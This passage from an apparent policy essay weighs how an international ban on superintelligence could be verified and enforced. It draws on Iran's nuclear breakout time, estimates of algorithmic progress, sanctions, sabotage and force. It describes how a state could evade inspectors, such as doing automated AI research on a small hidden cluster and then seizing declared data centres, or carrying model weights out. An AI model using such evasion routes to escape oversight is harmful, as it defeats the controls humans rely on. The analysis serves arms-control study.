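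Monitoring researchers could itself do harm. The draft proposes tracking where they work, and Scher's list includes monitoring software on their computers, offices without personal phones, searches of homes and files, and sting operations. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A state could silence a scientist by accusing them of restricted research, which would be easier if the evidence was secret.

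Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence carries a greater danger of tyranny, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also propose narrow powers, international oversight and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a remote danger. The safeguards would also work unevenly, since a researcher in the United States could challenge the monitoring in an independent court and one in China could not.

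American law offers an unsettled precedent for restricting research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research could be challenged on the same grounds, and if the courts struck it down, the United States would be in breach of its own treaty.

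The government also treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. In 1995, supporters of the encryption program PGP avoided the rule by printing its code in a book that people abroad could scan. Scher and colleagues cite the encryption controls as a precedent for restricting research, but the PGP case shows that such controls can do little once people want to share an idea.

The argument for accepting these burdens early is that they may grow as algorithms improve and ordinary computers become powerful enough to help build superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that plans for a later ban would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail. On that view, the choice is between monitoring some thousands of specialists now and monitoring almost everyone later. AI models that can do research make the choice less clear, because screening their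 use would already affect ordinary users as well as specialists.

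## Whether a violation would be found in time to stop it

Nitze's test of timely detection requires an estimate of the breakout time. Breakout time was also the main yardstick for the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for sanctions relief.

### A year's warning in Iran

For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, about 25 kg of highly enriched material. Roughly,

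breakout time = work still to be done ÷ work done per month

In 2013 Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. Enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort of reaching weapons grade. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time, the time it would have needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb, at two to three months. American negotiators had instructions to raise this to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). To do this, they limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges and keeping 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%.

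The year was meant to give other governments time to notice a violation, argue, apply pressure and, if that failed, use force. They would probably have had longer, because Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon. Former American officials thought this might take another year.

The figure assumed that Iran would use all its declared equipment. American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb at secret sites, which the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls a "sneak-out". Building a bomb at secret sites alone would have taken much longer, but the warning would have started only when somebody found them.

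The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. By November 2024 its breakout time had fallen to a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021), last updated in June 2025. Inspections were running late by then, so inspectors might not have noticed a breakout promptly. A short breakout time doesn't prove that a state wants a bomb. In June 2020, when Iran's estimated breakout time had dropped to three to six months, the State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon.

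### What a violator would already have

A government that openly broke a superintelligence ban would start with more of what it needed than Iran had. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, its declared data centres would still be full of working chips. Foreign inspectors could report being expelled, but could not stop soldiers from seizing the sites. The government would also have engineers who had trained frontier models before the ban, and copies of those models.

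China had very roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's smuggling estimates. Working together at a realistic speed, they could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals, in about two weeks. Google's 5 million could do it in six days. Chips scattered over many sites would work together less efficiently, so the real times would be longer, but probably not by years.

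These figures give only the time needed to cross a legal limit. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs, or whether present methods could produce one. The violator might first need to make discoveries that take a decade. Or the best existing models might be like Iran's 20% enriched uranium, with most of the work already done. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

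A hypothetical example shows how this uncertainty affects Nitze's test. Suppose a government thinks the breakout time lies between one month and ten years, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, such as one to two months or two to four. If the government needs two months to detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out, it has a 14% chance of being too late. The chance rises to 37% if it needs six months, and to 86% if it needs five years, the time the United States took to accuse Russia over its cruise missile.

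Other states would also have less time to act after a model was completed than after a stock of uranium was. Training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and Barnett points out that a state could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a cluster of only a few. Other states would therefore have to stop the project before training ended or start policing very small clusters everywhere.

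The parties could lengthen the breakout time by reducing what a violator starts with, as the Iran negotiators did. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on producing AI chips, which rival states could check fairly easily because a working chip plant is hard to hide. In 2025 they cited forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. With a tenth of the chips, the same training run takes ten times as long. But a moratorium leaves existing chips in place, so each year of delay in adopting it makes it less useful.

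### How quickly the requirement falls

If better algorithms and training data reduce the computation a violator needs at a steady rate, the requirement follows the formula

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ · 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *C*₀ is the computation needed today for some level of ability, *C*(*t*) is the computation needed after a time *t*, and *T* is the halving time. A widely used estimate from 2024, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, puts *T* at about eight months. At that rate, a result that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 10^24 after about ten halvings, or 6.6 years. If limits on research cut the pace to a tenth, *T* would be 80 months and the same thousandfold fall would take 66 years.

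Newer estimates show a faster decline. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess also covers the later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate left out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low computation. The requirement fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the lines are averaged.

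| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | From 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP | At a tenth of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 6.6 years | 66 years |
| Ho, low end | 2-fold | 12 months | 10 years | 100 years |
| Ho, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3 years | 30 years |
| Ho, high end | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| MIRI, fastest result | 60-fold | 2 months | 1.7 years | 17 years |

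The last column depends on a guess that research limits would work very well. If software progress under a ban were 50% a year, as Rahman assumed, a thousandfold fall would take 17 years.

The formula also assumes that the past rate applies to an ability nobody has reached. That rate was measured from developers matching existing models with less computation. Some of the saving comes from training a small model on a larger one's output. In an early case that Ho describes, the small model kept 97% of the larger one's ability for about 3% of the computation. A secret project trying to build the first superintelligence would have no larger model to copy, so the computation it needs might fall more slowly than the table suggests.

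If much of the progress so far came from methods that help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a ban that stopped runs from growing would slow further progress even without limits on research. Know-how is also unevenly spread. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the computation they needed for the same ability. An outsider would therefore start well behind the leading companies, but the American and Chinese governments could recruit staff from their own countries' companies.

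If the requirement keeps falling, ordinary computers will eventually be enough. Suppose a gaming graphics card does a tenth as much useful work as an H100, or about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. At Ho's rate, it would take about six years for a task that needs 10^27 FLOP today to shrink to a year's work for one such card. At the 2024 rate, it would take 13. This is a simplification, because a single card has too little memory for a large model, but a few dozen cards would cost less than a house. Barnett thinks that by then governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling computing. Barnett and colleagues give their lowest rating for technical readiness to several measures, including monitoring consumer hardware.

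Automated research could shorten *T* itself. Economists describe the effect with *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is above 1, AI that improves AI research speeds up its own improvement. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho doubts that the feedback would be explosive, because new methods need large training runs to show that they work, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a hundred-thousandfold gain in one year. That would make *T* about three weeks and cut the requirement from 10^27 to 10^24 in seven months. Another reason for doubt, which Phil Trammell gives in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, is that millions of virtual researchers might be unable to divide up the work and recombine the results.

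Automated research is particularly hard for inspectors to deal with because a government could combine a sneak-out with a breakout. It could use AI systems on a small hidden cluster to do research for years, reducing the computing power needed to build superintelligence, and seize its declared data centres only for the final training run. The other parties might detect nothing until the last few weeks.

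### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Most work on verification does not cover how to respond once a violation is detected. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not specify what should happen next. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and would go as far as destroying the violator's AI infrastructure if nothing else worked. Because either the United States or China could veto action against itself, the other would probably have to act alone or with its allies.

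Sanctions are the easiest response to agree on but also the slowest, and even successful ones usually take longer to work than a training run takes to finish. They could cut off new chips and spare parts, but would leave the violator with the chips it had. Iran spent almost three years under American "maximum pressure" sanctions after 2018 and responded by enriching more uranium and admitting inspectors to fewer places. Iran's case is an imperfect test of sanctions, because the United States had abandoned the deal first and Iran was pressing for relief.

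Sabotage could be faster. Barnett and colleagues discuss a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It does not require a treaty, and a cyberattack that corrupts a training run is less likely to start a war than a missile strike. But the attacker has to know where the project is, and the damage may not last. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them.

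The case for relying on force is that leaders who understood the danger would use it, and everyone would know that. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government which expects superintelligence to kill its own people has every reason to stop others from building it. Even a leader who did not believe in the danger would hesitate to defy a coalition of great powers that did. Barnett recognises that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, but expects that those worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would also be worried enough to enforce the rules.

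Governments could still fail to act on a suspected violation. The evidence would often be ambiguous, perhaps only a building giving off heat and one informant's account, and the most likely violators have nuclear weapons. The United States has bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but it has not bombed North Korea's since that country acquired a bomb.

A rough calculation shows how the two problems interact. Suppose a strike has an even chance of stopping a secret project that nothing else would stop, and a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war. Leaders who consider the project's success as bad as nuclear war should strike if they are more than 40% sure that the project exists. That threshold rises to 80% if they consider its success half as bad as nuclear war, and falls to 4% if they consider it ten times as bad.

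The advocates are probably right that leaders who feared extinction would act, even against a nuclear power. But those leaders would also act on very weak evidence. An innocent government would face a rival prepared to attack it over a 4% chance that it was violating the ban. It might open its data centres to remove the suspicion, as the advocates hope, or it might hide them to protect them from bombing.

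### What the attacks on Iran achieved

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for this kind of enforcement, but later events make it a mixed precedent.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

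The twelve-day campaign, which the United States joined, destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* describes a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency that put the setback to Iran's nuclear program at "maybe a few months". President Trump and other officials rejected that assessment.

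Iran's enriched uranium is a bigger problem. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% on the day the bombing started, but cannot say how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment it might be enough for ten bombs. Iran had told the agency that it would move nuclear material if attacked, and it had eight days between the first Israeli strikes and the American attack on its underground plant at Fordow. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* says it is unclear whether Iran used that time to move any.

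The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations. Trump offered no evidence that Iran was building a weapon or taking specific steps to restore its programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the agency did not see "a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". Governments sometimes act on ambiguous evidence, then, at least when the target has no nuclear weapons. The danger in this case was attacking a state that might not have been moving to build a weapon.

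Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. In the three months before the IAEA board met in November 2026, they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring confused the victim with the aggressor, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Satellite images have not made up for the missing inspections. They showed vehicles coming and going at the Isfahan tunnels early in 2026, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing there.

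Force worked in the sense that Iran still has no bomb, as far as anyone knows, and would probably need longer to enrich uranium than it did in early June 2025, because its main plants are in ruins. But breakout time depends on how much enriched material Iran has and how fast it can enrich more, and outsiders can no longer measure either. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that military action would only delay the programme and might persuade Iran that it needed a bomb. American intelligence judged in July 2026 that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

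An attack on data centres might gain more time than the attacks on Iran did. A large data centre is an ordinary building above ground, whereas Fordow is inside a mountain, and nobody can quickly move 100,000 chips and their cooling equipment. If inspectors controlled the chip factories, the violator could not replace what it lost. However, the weights and algorithms would survive, because someone could carry them out in a pocket. The attacker would also lose its inspectors in that country and the register of where the remaining chips were. Other parties to the ban would notice that declaring a data centre had helped a rival target it.

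### How long a ban would have to last

The proposals differ on how long a ban should last. The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, Miotti and colleagues want to prevent it for two decades, and Scher and colleagues would keep the ban until researchers could build such systems safely. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that it cannot, because researchers will eventually find much more efficient methods or somebody will get round the ban. It argues that monitoring strict enough to prevent this forever would mean draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. It presents a ban as a way to gain time, preferably several decades, in which biotechnology might produce people intelligent enough to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

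Twenty years at a tenth of the normal pace equals two years of normal progress. A result that needs 10^27 FLOP at the start of the ban would need about 10^26 by the end at the 2024 rate, 10^25 at Ho's, and 3 × 10^23 at MIRI's fastest. In the first two cases, inspectors would still be looking for fairly large projects when the ban ended. In the third, they would be looking for a few dozen chips and would have needed to tighten the rules long before then.

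Small yearly risks also add up. If the chance of a violator succeeding undetected is 1% each year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% over 20 years and 48% over 66 years. A permanent ban would need a yearly risk far lower than arms control can demonstrate.

A fixed end date gives every party a reason to prepare for it. The limits on Iran's centrifuges were due to expire after ten years and those on enrichment levels after fifteen, and critics objected that the deal only postponed the problem. Under a twenty-year halt to AI development, a government might spend the last few years collecting chips and ideas so that it could start ahead of its rivals. Scher and colleagues avoid a fixed date by tying the end to a research result, but the parties would have to agree that researchers had achieved it, and the country that expected to win a renewed race would probably be convinced first.

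### A supervised project for comparison

The longer a ban lasted, the less anyone would know about what a secret project could do. Legal AI research would have stopped, so nobody could say whether 10,000 hidden chips were still harmless after fifteen years. Some people have suggested that the international authorities run their own closely supervised project to find out. It would have about as many chips as the authorities thought a violator might have hidden, and its progress would show roughly how far the violator could have got.

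Scher discusses the idea without taking a firm position. He sometimes sees it as chasing a ghost off a cliff, because if no secret project existed, the authorities would be the only people advancing towards superintelligence, and they could lose control of the result or have it stolen. At other times he compares the project to hiring friendly hackers to test a computer system. He also points out that if international supervision made this work safe, the world would need supervised development more than a ban.

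The project could also mislead the parties. Its staff might miss an idea that the violator had found, or find one that the violator had missed, and its estimate would depend on a guess about how many chips were hidden. A more cautious version would only run small experiments to measure how fast the requirement was falling, which would help the parties decide when to lower their limits. This version would estimate *T* but not *C*₀, because nobody knows how to measure how much computation a superintelligence needs without coming close to building one.
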